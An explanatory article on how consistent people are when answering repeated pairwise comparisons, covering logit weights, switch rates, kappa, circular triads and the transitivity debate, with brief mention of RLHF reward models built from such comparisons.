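# How consistent people's answers to pairwise comparisons are, and what inconsistency does to the weights learned from them

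## How weights are calculated from pairwise choices

In a pairwise comparison, a person sees two options and chooses the one they think is better. A survey might describe two patients who both need a kidney when only one is available. Patient A would gain two decades of life from the transplant and has no dependent children; patient B would gain one decade and has one dependent child. A researcher then uses the person's choices across many such pairs to calculate weights, such as how much a decade of life counts relative to a dependent child. People sometimes contradict themselves, both within one questionnaire and when they answer the same questions again weeks later, and these contradictions can affect the weights.

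Health economists, among others, use these weights to value states of health. In *Scale and rate heterogeneity in the EQ-5D-5L valuation*, Jumamyradov, Craig and Jakubczyk (2024) estimated values for the EQ-5D-5L, a standard questionnaire that describes health on five dimensions with five levels each. They estimated the values first from the choices of 1,017 respondents and then from the paired comparisons of a second wave of 1,229. Health services compare treatments using quality-adjusted life years, which rely on such values to count a year in ill health as less than a year in full health.

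In a discrete choice experiment, each person makes a series of choices between options whose descriptions the researcher varies by design. Environmental economists use these surveys to study goods that have no market price. Brouwer, Logar and Sheremet (2016), in *Choice Consistency and Preference Stability in Test-Retests of Discrete Choice Experiment*, had 1,000 Swiss residents choose between plans for removing traces of medicines, pesticides and other chemicals from waste water. The plans differed in where they would cut the environmental risk, how soon research would clarify the risk to health, and how much they would add to the household's water bill. Each question also offered "no change" as a third option, and the arithmetic below extends to that case.

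AI developers use pairwise comparisons in training. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. People compare two answers from a language model, a separate reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the developers then tune the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

### One comparison and two weights

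Each patient in the example is a state, meaning a concrete outcome that a survey asks someone to judge. Life gained and number of dependent children are features of the state (economists say "attributes"). A weight is the number that says how much one unit of a feature adds to the state's value, and the value is the weighted sum of the features:

value of A = w₁ × a₁ + w₂ × a₂

Here a₁ is the decades patient A would gain, a₂ is the number of A's dependent children, and w₁ and w₂ are the two weights. Suppose the weights are 2 per decade and 1 per child. Patient A then scores 2 × 2 + 1 × 0 = 4 and patient B scores 2 × 1 + 1 × 1 = 3, so A leads by 1. The weights are invented, but the features come from *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), in which the same people chose between kidney patients over two weeks.

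A weight depends on the unit of its feature. A weight of 2 per decade is the same as 0.2 per year, so a small weight need not mean an unimportant feature. The sum also assumes that a second child adds exactly as much as the first, and that a decade of life adds the same amount whether or not the patient has children. A researcher who doubts the second assumption can add terms for combinations of features. Szinay, Cameron and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Uptake of Digital Health Products*, a tutorial built around a survey on smoking-cessation apps, left such terms out because they had no evidence that the features interacted.

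To get from values to choices, the researcher needs a choice model, a formula that turns a difference in value into a probability of choosing. The most widely used is the logit model, which for pairs also goes by the name Bradley-Terry. According to this model, the log-odds of choosing A over B equal the sum of each weight times the difference in its feature:

ln( P(A) / P(B) ) = w₁ × (a₁ − b₁) + w₂ × (a₂ − b₂)

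The log-odds are the natural logarithm of P(A)/P(B), the chance of choosing A divided by the chance of choosing B. They equal D, which is A's value minus B's value, so P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−D)).

With weights of 2 per decade and 1 per child, a patient who is one decade ahead and otherwise equal has D = 2, and the person chooses that patient 88.1% of the time. A patient who is one child ahead has D = 1 and is chosen 73.1% of the time. D is also 1 for the pair at the start of this section, so the person chooses A 73.1% of the time. If one patient leads by a decade and the other by two children, D = 0 and the person chooses each half the time. If one patient leads by both a decade and a child, D = 3, and the person still chooses the other patient 4.7% of the time, even though that patient is ahead on neither.

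Estimation works backwards from choices to weights. If people chose the patient with the extra decade in 881 of 1,000 answers, the weight on a decade is ln(881/119), or 2.0. Real surveys rarely isolate one feature this way, so software searches for the weights that make the full set of answers most probable. Suppose ten answers compare patients who differ only in that one has one more child, and seven favor that patient. A weight of 1 makes those answers about three times as probable as a weight of 2 does, and the best-fitting weight is ln(7/3), about 0.85.

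Reward models for language models often use the same formula to turn a difference in value into a probability. But a neural network computes each answer's value directly from its text, without a list of features chosen in advance.

### Why a changed answer does not refute the model

The percentages come from random utility theory. *Logit* (Train, 2009) splits the value a person gets from an option into a part the researcher can write down, here the weighted sum, and a remainder the researcher treats as random. The person chooses whichever option has the higher total. If the remainders follow the extreme value distribution, a bell-like curve, the result is the logit formula.

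The remainder can represent differences between people or variation within one person. Daniel McFadden, who turned the theory into a practical method, recalls in Access Magazine that he reasoned from a distribution of tastes, in which each person has a tipping point and the spread of tipping points produces the probabilities. Under this interpretation, 88.1% is a share of people, each of whom could always give the same answer. But the remainder can also vary within a person, because attention and mood shift from one question to the next, and 88.1% is then a share of that person's answers.

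The basic logit model assumes that observed choices are independent, which Szinay and colleagues note among its limitations. If that holds when one person answers the same 73.1% comparison twice, the two answers will differ with probability 2 × 0.731 × 0.269, or 39%. For the 88.1% comparison, the probability is 21%. The model therefore predicts that people will sometimes change their answers, and how often. Evidence against it would be too many changes where one state is far ahead, or too few where the two are close. Under the model, a person has about a 4% chance of giving ten identical answers to a 73.1% comparison.

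Szinay and colleagues showed one of their 12 choice tasks a second time. They say that answering the repeated task differently does not violate random utility theory. They kept the respondents who did so, because excluding them might have biased the results or made the estimates less precise. They were following Lancsar and Louviere (2006), who warn of both problems in *Deleting 'irrational' responses from discrete choice experiments* and add that answers that look irrational may express valid preferences.

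Some variation in a person's answers is necessary to calculate her weights. If someone with a weight of 2 for an extra decade and 1 for an extra child answered without noise, she would choose the decade every time. The researcher would learn that a decade counts for more, but not how much more, and the best-fitting weights would grow without limit.

Random utility models allow for inconsistent answers, perhaps too readily. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that when someone prefers A in 75% of contexts, a researcher may treat this as a weak preference of a definite size (the log-odds are ln 3, or about 1.1). They object that the same method does not distinguish a weak preference from no preference, or from answers that depend on the wording and order of the options. A person who considers two patients exactly equal and a person who has no view about kidney allocation both choose each patient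 half the time. To tell them apart, the researcher needs to ask about other pairs, where the person with a view will favor one patient.

### Only the product of weight and scale shows up in the data

The formula so far leaves the size of the noise implicit. If Anna has weights of 2 and 1, and Ben has weights of 4 and 2 but twice as much noise, their choice probabilities are identical in every comparison. *Quantifying Theory in Politics* (2023) gives the general argument that dividing the weights and the noise by the same number produces a new model that generates exactly the same data, so no amount of data can show which model is right.

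Researchers work around this by fixing the noise at a standard size. *logitr* (2022), the paper on a software package for these models, explains that the estimated weights are then the underlying weights divided by the size of the noise. Each estimate is therefore the underlying weight multiplied by a common factor, called scale, which rises as answers become less noisy. If the noise around weights of 2 and 1 doubles, the estimates fall to 1 and 0.5.

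| Comparison, with underlying weights 2 and 1 | Chance of choosing A | Same, with twice the noise |
|---|---|---|
| A leads by one decade and one child | 95.3% | 81.8% |
| A leads by one decade | 88.1% | 73.1% |
| A leads by one child | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| A leads by one decade, B by one child | 73.1% | 62.2% |
| A leads by one decade, B by two children | 50% | 50% |

Every choice is a coin toss if noise is infinite, and the better state always wins if there is no noise. The Transport and Mobility Laboratory's lecture slides *Multinomial logit*, which give these limits, also include a warning that the scale still exists even though nobody can identify it. This causes trouble when a researcher compares people. *Experimental measurement of preferences in health care using best-worst scaling (BWS)* explains that if scale varies from person to person, it raises or lowers all of a person's weights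 in proportion, so a respondent who is only answering more erratically can seem to care half as much as another about everything.

Ratios between weights don't depend on the scale. A decade is worth two children whether the weights on a decade and a child are 2 and 1 or 1 and 0.5. If one of the features is a cost, dividing another feature's weight by the weight on cost and dropping the minus sign gives willingness to pay, the ratio that environmental economists usually want. Boerstler and colleagues instead rescaled each participant's weights so that their squares added up to 1, which turns both pairs of weights above into 0.89 and 0.45. The rescaled weights no longer contain any information about how noisy the person's answers were.

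### Three things that "consistent" can mean

Researchers use the word "consistent" for at least three properties, and a person can have one without the others.

The narrowest definition of choice consistency, used by Brouwer and colleagues, is picking the same alternative when offered the same set again. A researcher can check this by counting how often the answers match, without a model.

Consistency can also mean giving answers that fit a single ordering of the states from best to worst. No ordering fits the answers of someone who picks A over B, B over C and C over A. She might still be perfectly consistent in the narrow sense of giving the same answers every time.

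Consistency can also mean keeping the same weights over time. A person might answer with weights of 2 and 1 in May and with weights of 1 and 2 in November. Her choices in each month could fit an ordering perfectly, but the two orderings would differ, and an average of the two sets of weights would describe her in neither month. Even a person whose weights never change will give different answers 39% of the time when asked twice to make a comparison in which she has a 73.1% chance of choosing one of the options.

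Testing whether two surveys give the same weights is difficult because the scale can also differ between them. Brouwer and colleagues first tested whether one set of weights could fit both surveys when the scale was free to differ. If it could, they then tested whether the scale had changed. If it could not, the procedure could not show whether only the weights had changed or the scale had changed too.

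### Where inconsistency comes from

A single changed answer could have any of these sources, and they do different things to the learned weights:

- Near tie: the person values the two states almost equally, so a small fluctuation decides the answer.
- Lapse: the person answers without regard to the content, through inattention or error.
- Drift: the person's weights or noise change systematically as the questions go on.
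- Constructed preference: the person forms the preference while answering, out of whatever the question makes salient.
- Non-attitude: the person has no opinion on the question and answers anyway.
- Real change of mind: the person has come to weigh the features differently, for instance after learning something, and would stand by the new answer.

These categories are not sharply separated. A change in the noise alone does not change a person's values; *Exploring the importance of controlling heteroskedasticity and heterogeneity in health valuation*, a study of Dutch EQ-5D-5L data, classes it as a difference in behaviour, not preference. Drift in the weights is harder to distinguish from a change of mind, especially if the early questions helped the person work out what she thinks. Ghafouri and colleagues grant that non-attitudes and constructed preferences overlap strongly, and use the content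 of the question to tell them apart. They call an unstable answer a non-attitude if the question offers no plausible basis for a preference. They call it constructed if the question raises several legitimate considerations that favour different answers, and they think such an answer still carries some information about what the person values.

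## Asking the same question twice in one sitting

The simplest way to check a person's answers is to show the same comparison again later in the questionnaire. Researchers call this a stability test, and the repeated comparison is a repeat item. In their survey on smoking-cessation apps, Szinay and colleagues repeated the fourth choice task later and excluded the extra answer from the estimation.

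A repeated question can come very soon after the original. *Applying discrete choice modelling in a priority setting* (Seghieri, Mengoni and Nuti, 2013) reports telephone interviews with 3,263 residents of Tuscany about how they wanted their family doctor's practice to work. Pilot interviews had suggested that people could manage four choices at most, so the fourth question repeated the first.

People asked the same question twice in one sitting may remember their first answer and repeat it. If half of them do, only half as many will change their answer as otherwise would, and the answers will look more stable than they are. Liebe, Meyerhoff and Hartje (2012), in *Test–Retest Reliability of Choice Experiments in Environmental Valuation*, give this as a reason to wait before asking again, but note that a long wait leaves time for circumstances and attitudes to change. Within one sitting, all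 a researcher can do is put more questions in between.

Layout also affects whether repeated answers match. Someone who always clicks the left-hand option without reading will give the same answer both times if patient A stays on the left, but a different one if A moves to the right. Similarly, someone who reads only the top of a list of features can look perfectly consistent as long as the list stays the same. When Szinay and colleagues piloted their survey on 49 people, the feedback suggested that participants tended to ignore the last two features, which were also the wordiest, so the researchers changed the order.

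Shuffling the positions and the features exposes both habits, but a changed answer can then come from the new layout as well as from ordinary noise. A researcher who shuffles for a random half of the respondents can estimate how much the layout contributes to the changed answers.

### From choice probabilities to switch rates

Suppose a person chooses A with probability p each time, and her second answer does not depend on her first. She can change her answer in two ways. She chooses A and then B with probability p(1 − p), and B and then A with probability (1 − p)p. The switch rate, the chance that her two answers differ, is the sum:

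switch rate = 2p(1 − p)

Someone who departs from her usual answer 14% of the time has p = 0.86, so her switch rate is 2 × 0.86 × 0.14, or 24%. This is higher than 14% because one unusual answer produces a mismatch, and she has two chances to give one.

The formula can also be used to calculate the share of unusual answers from the switch rate. If s is the switch rate, the share is (1 − √(1 − 2s)) / 2. A switch rate of 10% implies that about 5% of answers are unusual, and a rate of 30% implies about 18%.

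If a person's answers are independent draws with fixed probabilities, the switch rate between two options cannot exceed 50%, the rate for a coin toss. A higher rate means this assumption is wrong. For example, someone who always clicks left will switch every time if the options swap sides. With three or more options, the switch rate under the same assumption is 1 minus the sum of the squared probabilities, so it is 67% for three equally likely options.

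### Why a coin toss can score 75%

Another common measure is response stability, the share of a person's answers to a repeated item that match their most frequent answer. Someone who answers an item twice by tossing a coin will score 75% on average, because the two answers match half the time, for a score of 100%, and differ half the time, for a score of 50%.

More repeats lower this floor, but slowly. Someone who answers a question ten times by tossing a coin will often get a split of six to four or seven to three, and the more frequent answer counts as their usual one, so their average score is still 62%.

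| Times the person answers | Average response stability, coin toss | Average response stability, 14% unusual answers |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 75.0% | 88.0% |
| 4 | 68.8% | 86.5% |
| 10 | 62.3% | 86.0% |

A stability of 75% is therefore no better than guessing if people answered twice, but well above guessing if they answered ten times. The chance that any two of a person's answers match does not depend on how often they answer. It is 50% for the coin tosser and 76% for the other person.

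Even 50% is the right benchmark only when both options are equally popular. Kappa is a measure that adjusts for this:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

To get the chance agreement, the researcher multiplies each option's share of the first answers by its share of the second answers and adds the products. Kappa is 0 if people's answers match only as often as expected by chance and 1 if they always match.

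Bryan and colleagues (2000), whose study Liebe and colleagues summarise, asked 585 British undergraduates to choose between treatments for knee injuries. The students made eight choices and then immediately made eight more, four of which duplicated earlier ones. Their answers to the duplicates matched 86% of the time. If the two options were equally popular, chance agreement was 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.5, and kappa was (0.86 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.72. Liebe and colleagues report a coefficient of 0.71. A widely used grading counts 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement, though Liebe and colleagues call such gradations arbitrary.

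When the students answered again two weeks later, 86% of their answers matched, as before, but kappa was 0.65. Lopsided choices can lower kappa at the same level of agreement because they make more answers match by chance. If 72% of answers favor one option, chance agreement is 60%, and 86% agreement gives a kappa of 0.65.

A low kappa need not mean that people contradict themselves often. As an extreme case, suppose every student has the same 95% chance of choosing A each time. About 90% of the repeated answers will match, but kappa will be zero, because a student's first answer does not help to predict her second. For a single comparison, kappa depends on whether people differ from one another in a stable way.

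### How often people change their answers in surveys

For *The Internal Validity of Discrete Choice Experiment Data* (2019), Johnson, Yang and Reed wrote a program that runs up to six checks on data from a choice experiment. They invited 67 researchers who had published studies to send in their results, and 21 did, for 55 data sets. The stability test had the highest failure rate.

The choice model predicts something like this even for attentive people. One of the other checks uses a dominated option, which is no better than the alternative on any feature and worse on at least one. In the kidney example from the previous section, a person fails that check only 4.7% of the time, but she changes her answer to a repeated question 21% of the time if the patients differ by a decade and 39% if they differ by a child. More "failures" on the stability test therefore don't show that it detects more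 carelessness.

In the Tuscan survey, 11% of respondents changed their answer. Seghieri and colleagues considered this acceptable because earlier studies had reported rates from 1% to 25%. Respondents had to choose between two practices that differed in waiting time, diagnostic facilities and who would see the patient.

The 11% switch rate is lower than the fitted model would suggest. The main model gave every respondent the same weights and predicted 76% of the answers correctly. If the other 24% were noise within each person, between 24% and 36% of people should have changed their answer to the repeated question. (The rate is 36% if every comparison split 76 to 24, and 24% if people were unanimous on about half the comparisons and evenly split on the rest.) Much of the model's error probably came from steady disagreement between people with different preferences. Memory would also have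 lowered the switch rate, because only two questions separated the repeated question from the original.

Kumar, Tele and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding depression treatment and perinatal service preferences of Kenyan pregnant adolescents*, found far less agreement. In Nairobi, 153 pregnant adolescents made ten choices between two packages of care, with the option of taking neither, then repeated one of them. Only 57.9% gave the same answer both times.

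The option of taking neither package changes the chance agreement, but only 3.9% of the participants took it the first time and 7.9% the second time. Chance agreement is therefore about 45% or more, compared with 33% for three equally popular options, and kappa is about 0.24 or less. With one repeated choice per person, sampling error alone could move the 57.9% agreement by about 8 percentage points in either direction, so agreement in the wider population may have been only slightly better than chance.

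The weights from this survey are hard to reconcile with so many changed answers. Kumar and colleagues conclude that participants understood the survey well, because most weights were statistically significant and had the expected sign. But the average weights include −38 for attending a clinic together with older mothers and 20 for training in parenting skills instead of peer support. In a logit model, a person chooses an option 99.3% of the time if its total weight is only 5 higher than the alternative's. If weights this large described individual participants, nearly all of them would have given the same answer twice.

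It is not clear why agreement was so much lower in Nairobi than in Tuscany. The Kenyan survey had eight features instead of three and 11 questions instead of four, and the participants were much younger.

Repeating several questions gives a better idea of who is inconsistent than repeating one. Among the undergraduates choosing knee treatments, 57% gave matching answers to all four duplicates. If every student had an 86% chance of matching on each duplicate, 55% would have matched on all four. If 28% of students had answered at random and the rest had never changed their answers, overall agreement would also have been 86%, but 74% of students would have matched on all four. The observed 57% is much closer to 55%, so most of the changed answers probably came from students who were occasionally inconsistent, not from a careless minority.

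In *The first time is the hardest*, Carlsson, Raun Mørkbak and Bøye Olsen (2010) asked respondents to make 16 choices about chicken breast fillets, with the last eight identical to the first eight. This let them fit a model to each half and compare the noise as well as the weights. The answers were less noisy the second time, mainly because the first question had produced noisier answers than any that followed. Repeating the opening question, as Seghieri and colleagues did, may therefore test people on their least reliable answer.

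### Repeated choices between gambles

Experimental economists and psychologists have repeated many more questions per person, usually about gambles with stated chances of winning or losing small amounts of money. Hey and Orme (1994), in *Investigating Generalizations of Expected Utility Theory Using Experimental Data*, gave subjects 100 pairs of gambles on two occasions. They used the answers to compare expected utility theory, in which people weight the value of each outcome by its probability, with several more general theories.

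Hey later had people go through a set of gambles five times, and 89.8% of their answers matched from one round to the next. Spicer, Mullett and Sanborn (2024), who cite that figure in *Repeated risky choices become more consistent with themselves but not expected value*, had participants go through a smaller version of the set, with 50 pairs, four times in one session. When every round was compared with every other, 80.7% of the answers matched. Hey compared only neighbouring rounds, which probably explains part of the difference.

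Carelessness is unlikely to account for much of that 19.3%. The participants knew that the experimenters would pick one of their choices at random and play it for real money. Spicer and colleagues also included three pairs in which one gamble was clearly better, and removed 11 of the 166 participants for choosing the better gamble fewer than 10 times out of 12. Someone choosing at random would pass this check about 2% of the time. The switch rate comes from the other 47 pairs and the remaining 155 participants.

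The researchers suspected that some of the switching came from the order of the questions, since a prize can look large after a run of small ones. They showed each participant two rounds in one order and two in another. Answers were no more likely to match when the order was the same. In a second experiment, 28 people answered a different set of questions 12 times over three days, with 76.0% agreement, and order again made no difference.

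Answers matched more often when the gambles were further apart in expected value, as the choice model predicts. But they also matched more often when the two rounds were closer together and when the rounds came later in the session. Neither pattern can occur if answers are independent and their probability is fixed. The 2p(1 − p) formula is therefore an approximation here, and p can shift within an hour.

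As participants became more consistent over the four rounds, they less often made the better choice by the usual standard, which is the gamble with the higher expected value. They increasingly chose the gamble with the smaller chance of the worst outcome. Spicer and colleagues think participants may have come to rely on simple rules, but a growing preference for safety would produce much the same data.

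Some experiments repeat only choices between options that the person values almost equally. To measure attitudes to risk, researchers often adjust one gamble step by step until the person is nearly indifferent between it and another. In *Experience and rationality under risk*, each subject repeated one choice from the end of such a sequence, and 70.8% of the answers matched. According to the paper, reversal rates of up to a third are common in this literature.

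In *Ambiguity preferences for health*, a similar experiment with gambles on health, people gave the same answer 76% of the time when a close choice was repeated. When the researchers repeated a whole sequence, people still became indifferent at nearly the same point, with a correlation between the two runs of 0.92 for gambles with known probabilities and 0.93 for gambles with unknown ones. This is what one would expect if most reversals were near ties, where a reversal hardly moves the estimate.

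### What one repeated question can show about a person

Suppose that 900 of 1,000 respondents depart from their usual answer 14% of the time, and the other 100 answer every question at random. If one question is repeated, about 217 of the first group and 50 of the second will change their answer. About four in five of those who change are therefore answering normally, while half of the random responders go undetected. A single repeated question is too little evidence to judge any one respondent, let alone exclude them.

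Repeating more comparisons gives a more precise estimate of one person's switch rate, but it takes about 70 repeats to get within 10 percentage points when the true rate is 24%. Szinay and colleagues cite a review in which most choice experiments had between 7 and 16 choices in total.

A single repeat item is more useful for a group. With enough respondents, it gives a good estimate of the average switch rate for that comparison, but it doesn't show how switching is distributed among them. A rate of 20% could mean that everyone departs from their usual answer 11% of the time, or that 40% of people answer at random and the rest never change. Asking a third time doesn't distinguish these two cases, because all three answers match 70% of the time in both. Asking a fourth time does, because 6% of people in the first case and 15% in the second will have chosen each option twice.

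Whether a changed answer is evidence of a lapse in attention also depends on the comparison. Suppose a person choosing between two kidney patients gives a weight of 2 to each decade and 1 to each child. If one patient is ahead on both features, her switch rate is 9%, so a change is some evidence of a lapse. If one patient leads by a decade and the other by two children, her switch rate is 50% even if she reads every word, so a change gives no information about her attention.

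Matching answers can also mislead. A respondent who ignores life gained and always picks the patient with more children will give the same answer to any repeated question where the patients have different numbers of children, whether that rule is her considered view or just a quick way to finish the survey.

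## Whether a person's answers fit one ordering

Someone who chooses kidney patient A over B, B over C, and C over A contradicts herself, even if she gives the same answers every time. No set of weights fits all three choices, because weights give each patient a single score, and if A scores higher than B and B higher than C, C cannot score higher than A.

A person's preferences are transitive if, whenever she prefers A to B and B to C, she also prefers A to C. If she instead chooses C over A, her three choices form a loop, called a circular triad. Hougaard, Tjur and Østerdal (2006) point out in *Testing preference axioms in discrete choice experiments* that random utility models assume transitivity. A researcher who fits a logit model to answers full of loops will still get weights that rank every state. To look for loops, the researcher has to show the same states in several pairings. But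 choice experiments usually describe new states in each question, and few of the 55 data sets that Johnson and colleagues collected included a test of transitivity.

### Counting the loops

In 1940 Maurice Kendall and Bernard Babington Smith published a quick way to count loops when a person has compared every pair in a set. In a triad without a loop, exactly one state beats both of the others. A state that won a of its comparisons is therefore at the top of a(a − 1)/2 such triads. With n states, subtracting these from the total number of triads leaves the loops:

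circular triads = n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6 − Σ a(a − 1)/2

Suppose someone compares five patients in all ten pairs. One patient wins four times, another wins three times, and the other three win once each. The first patient beats both others in six of the ten triads and the second does so in three, so the remaining triad is circular.

Kendall and Babington Smith turned the count into a coefficient of consistence, which is 1 minus the number of loops divided by the largest number possible. For n items, the largest number is (n³ − n)/24 if n is odd and (n³ − 4n)/24 if n is even. For five patients, the largest number is 5, so one loop gives a coefficient of 0.8.

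Three choices can come out in eight ways, two of which are loops, so if someone answers by tossing a coin, a quarter of triads are circular on average. Such random answers still give a coefficient above zero. With five states they average 2.5 loops and a coefficient of 0.5, and with ten states they average 30 loops and a coefficient of 0.25.

How much one mistake lowers the coefficient depends on which pair it involves. Suppose someone's answers follow her ranking of five patients, except that she once picks the worst patient over the best. That answer creates three loops and lowers her coefficient to 0.4, below the coin tosser's average, although her other nine answers match her ranking. If she had instead reversed two neighbours in the ranking, there would be no loops, because her answers would fit a ranking with those two swapped. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity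 of Preferences*, give a more extreme example with 102 objects, where reversing one pair creates a single loop and reversing another creates 100.

### How many loops come from noise alone

Someone with perfectly transitive preferences will still produce loops if her answers are noisy. Suppose she chooses A over B 80% of the time and B over C 80% of the time. Each has odds of 4 to 1, and in the logit model the odds multiply, so she chooses A over C with odds of 16 to 1, or 94.1% of the time. If her three answers are independent, the probability that she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.059, or 3.8%. The opposite loop has probability 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.941, which is also 3.8%. In total, 7.5% of triads like this one are circular.

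| Chance of choosing A over B, and B over C | Chance of choosing A over C | Circular triads |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 25.0% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 22.2% |
| 70% | 84.5% | 15.2% |
| 80% | 94.1% | 7.5% |
| 90% | 98.8% | 2.0% |

The number of loops depends partly on how close the states are in value. A researcher who picks states that people find hard to compare will find many loops, even if nobody's preferences are circular.

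One way to distinguish intransitive preferences from noise is to compare how often loops run in each direction. In the logit model both directions are always equally likely, so an excess of one suggests something other than noise. But this doesn't hold for every model of noise. Suppose a person ranks A above B above C and gives the wrong answer 10% of the time, however far apart the states are. She will choose A over B, B over C and C over A in 8.1% of triads, since this takes only one mistake. The opposite loop takes two mistakes and appears in 0.9%. The first loop is therefore nine times as common as the second, even though her preferences are transitive.

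### Tversky's gambles

The best-known evidence for real circular preferences is Amos Tversky's 1969 paper *Intransitivity of Preferences*. He used five gambles, each with a slightly better chance of winning and a slightly smaller prize than the one before. In 2007 dollars, they ran from a 7 in 24 chance of $28.00 to an 11 in 24 chance of $22.40. Someone who ignores small differences in the odds will pick the larger prize when comparing neighbouring gambles. When she compares the first gamble with the fifth, she may notice the larger difference in odds and pick the fifth, which makes her choices circular.

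Tversky selected eight people from 18 volunteers in a preliminary session, then showed them each of the ten pairs of gambles 20 times, with other gambles in between. He counted a person as preferring one gamble to another if she chose it more than half the time. By this criterion, some of the eight had circular preferences.

Regenwetter and colleagues object to the criterion. They imagine a professor who teaches in three different buildings on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. When a student offers her two places to meet, she picks the nearer one. Near building A, her order is A, B, C. Near B it is B, C, A, and near C it is C, A, B. Over the term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a loop, even though her choices on any given day fit a single ranking.

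They propose a different test. If a person has some ranking in mind at every moment, though not always the same one, her choice probabilities must satisfy the triangle inequality:

P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1

The professor just passes, since 2/3 + 2/3 − 1/3 = 1. Someone who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time and A over C only 70% of the time fails, with a total of 1.1, even though her majority choices contain no loop. Her first two percentages require A to be above B and B above C together at least 80% of the time, so she should choose A over C at least that often.

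When they applied this test to Tversky's data, six of the eight people had choice proportions outside the limits, but only one person's were statistically significantly outside. They then repeated the experiment with 18 students who had not been preselected, and added two more sets of gambles. Each student made 818 choices. Two of the 54 data sets showed significant violations, fewer than the 5% expected by chance. However, both came from the same student, each with a p-value below 0.01, so chance is a less convincing explanation for that student's results.

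Passing this test shows that a person's answers are compatible with transitive preferences, but someone with no preferences at all could also pass. A person who answered by tossing a coin would pass, because 0.5 + 0.5 − 0.5 is 0.5, well within the test's limit. One student's answers to a set of gambles contained 49 loops in 200 triads, almost exactly what coin tossing would produce, and they fitted the model perfectly.

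Hougaard and colleagues suggest a more cautious version of Tversky's approach, which looks for loops only among pairs where one option's share of the choices differs significantly from 50% after correcting for the number of pairs. With five states and 20 repeats of each pair, a person must choose the same state at least 17 times for the pair to count. This removes loops caused by near ties, but it still defines preference by majority, so it would find a loop in the professor's choices if she went to enough meetings.

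### Birnbaum's reply

Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for circular preferences is weak but thinks the new test is too lenient. His main objection is that choice proportions don't show which answers a person gave together. Suppose someone answers the same three pairs 100 times. In 66 rounds she chooses A over B, B over C and C over A, and in the other 34 she makes the opposite three choices. Every round is circular, yet her proportions are almost the same as the professor's and satisfy the triangle inequality.

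Birnbaum therefore analyses whole patterns of answers with a "true and error" model. In this model, a person's true preferences, which may be circular, stay fixed within one round of questions, and each answer has some chance of being an error. If each question appears twice in a round, the researcher can estimate the error rate e from the switch rate, which is 2e(1 − e). This is the previous section's formula, with errors in place of unusual answers. The researcher can then estimate how many people have circular true preferences.

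Birnbaum and Gutierrez applied the model to 327 people who chose between gambles like Tversky's, with prizes 100 times as large. They estimated that about 1% of people had circular preferences among the three gambles they analysed this way. Of the 183 people who changed at most one of their ten answers when asked the same questions again, 141 had the same transitive ranking.

The test based on proportions assumes that a person's answers are independent of one another, and the two sides also disagree about whether they are. Birnbaum reanalysed the 18 students' data and found that 15 of them gave more similar answers in rounds that were closer together. Cha, Choi and colleagues (2013), in *Birnbaum’s (2012) statistical tests of independence have unknown Type-I error rates*, reply that nobody knows how often his later tests reject independence when it holds, and that the same data pass an established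 test of independence. Spicer and colleagues found that answers to gambles match more often when the rounds are closer together, which supports Birnbaum.

Birnbaum's model can also find loops that Regenwetter and colleagues' test misses. In 12 of 20 rounds, one student chose gamble C over B, D over C, E over D and B over E, yet their test had found no significant violation in that student's answers. Birnbaum calculates that a transitive person with independent answers would produce this result at most 0.8% of the time, but he adds that such a pattern could have appeared in any of five sets of four gambles, so the loop may not be real.

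More recent work attributes more of the loops to circular preferences. Alos Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024) used response times as well as choices to separate preferences from noise in two existing data sets. They concluded that a substantial proportion of the loops were genuine and that no model with transitive preferences and noisy choices could account for them. This doesn't necessarily conflict with Birnbaum's estimate of 1%, which is a share of people, not of loops. If loops are rare, most people's preferences can be transitive even if half the loops are genuine.

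### Health states and moral choices

Gambles like Tversky's are designed to produce loops, and loops seem less common elsewhere. Schmidt and Stolpe (2011), in *Transitivity in health utility measurement*, tested whether people's choices between health states were transitive, using a design that allowed for errors. They found neither substantial nor systematic violations.

For moral choices, the most direct evidence is *(Ir)rationality of Moral Judgment*, a paper in *Perspectives on Psychological Science* that claims to give the first mathematically correct test of whether moral preferences are transitive. It compares three models using data from 28 people. In the first, the weak utility model, each person has one fixed ranking and answers according to it, with some noise. The second is the same but allows only a little noise. In the third, the general random utility model, each person always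 has some ranking in mind, but it is uncertain which one.

The first and third models were consistent with the data of all 28 people. The second performed poorly. The third did best in a Bayesian comparison, which penalises a model for being compatible with too many possible results.

The second model's failure is more informative for learning weights than the other two models' success. It means that people's moral answers varied too much to come from a single ranking with occasional slips. The other two models allow so much variation that the answers of someone with no moral view on the questions could fit them. If the third model is right, a single set of weights describes a kind of average over the rankings a person moves between, and that average may not match any of them.

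*A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent* tests moral judgments with 21 versions of a wartime dilemma in which bombing civilians would bring an earlier surrender and save soldiers' lives. Participants judged how many civilians it would be right to sacrifice, and many chose a compromise that sacrificed some civilians to save some soldiers. Their judgments satisfied the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, a condition that rules out loops when people choose from a range of options instead of a pair.

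### Dominated options

Transitive preferences can still be strange. For example, someone might always prefer the kidney patient with less to gain from a transplant. A researcher can detect this by including a dominated option, such as a patient who would gain less and has fewer children than the other patient. The person should choose the other patient if she thinks that more of a good feature is never worse.

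To test whether people avoid dominated options (those worse in some respect and better in none), the researcher has to know which level of each feature people prefer. Rockers, Jaskiewicz and colleagues (2012), in *Preferences for working in rural clinics among trainee health professionals in Uganda*, asked students to choose between jobs that differed in salary, length of commitment (two years or five) and other features. Everyone presumably prefers a higher salary. But some students might want the security of a five-year post, so a job with a lower salary and a longer commitment is not clearly dominated by one with a higher salary and a shorter commitment.

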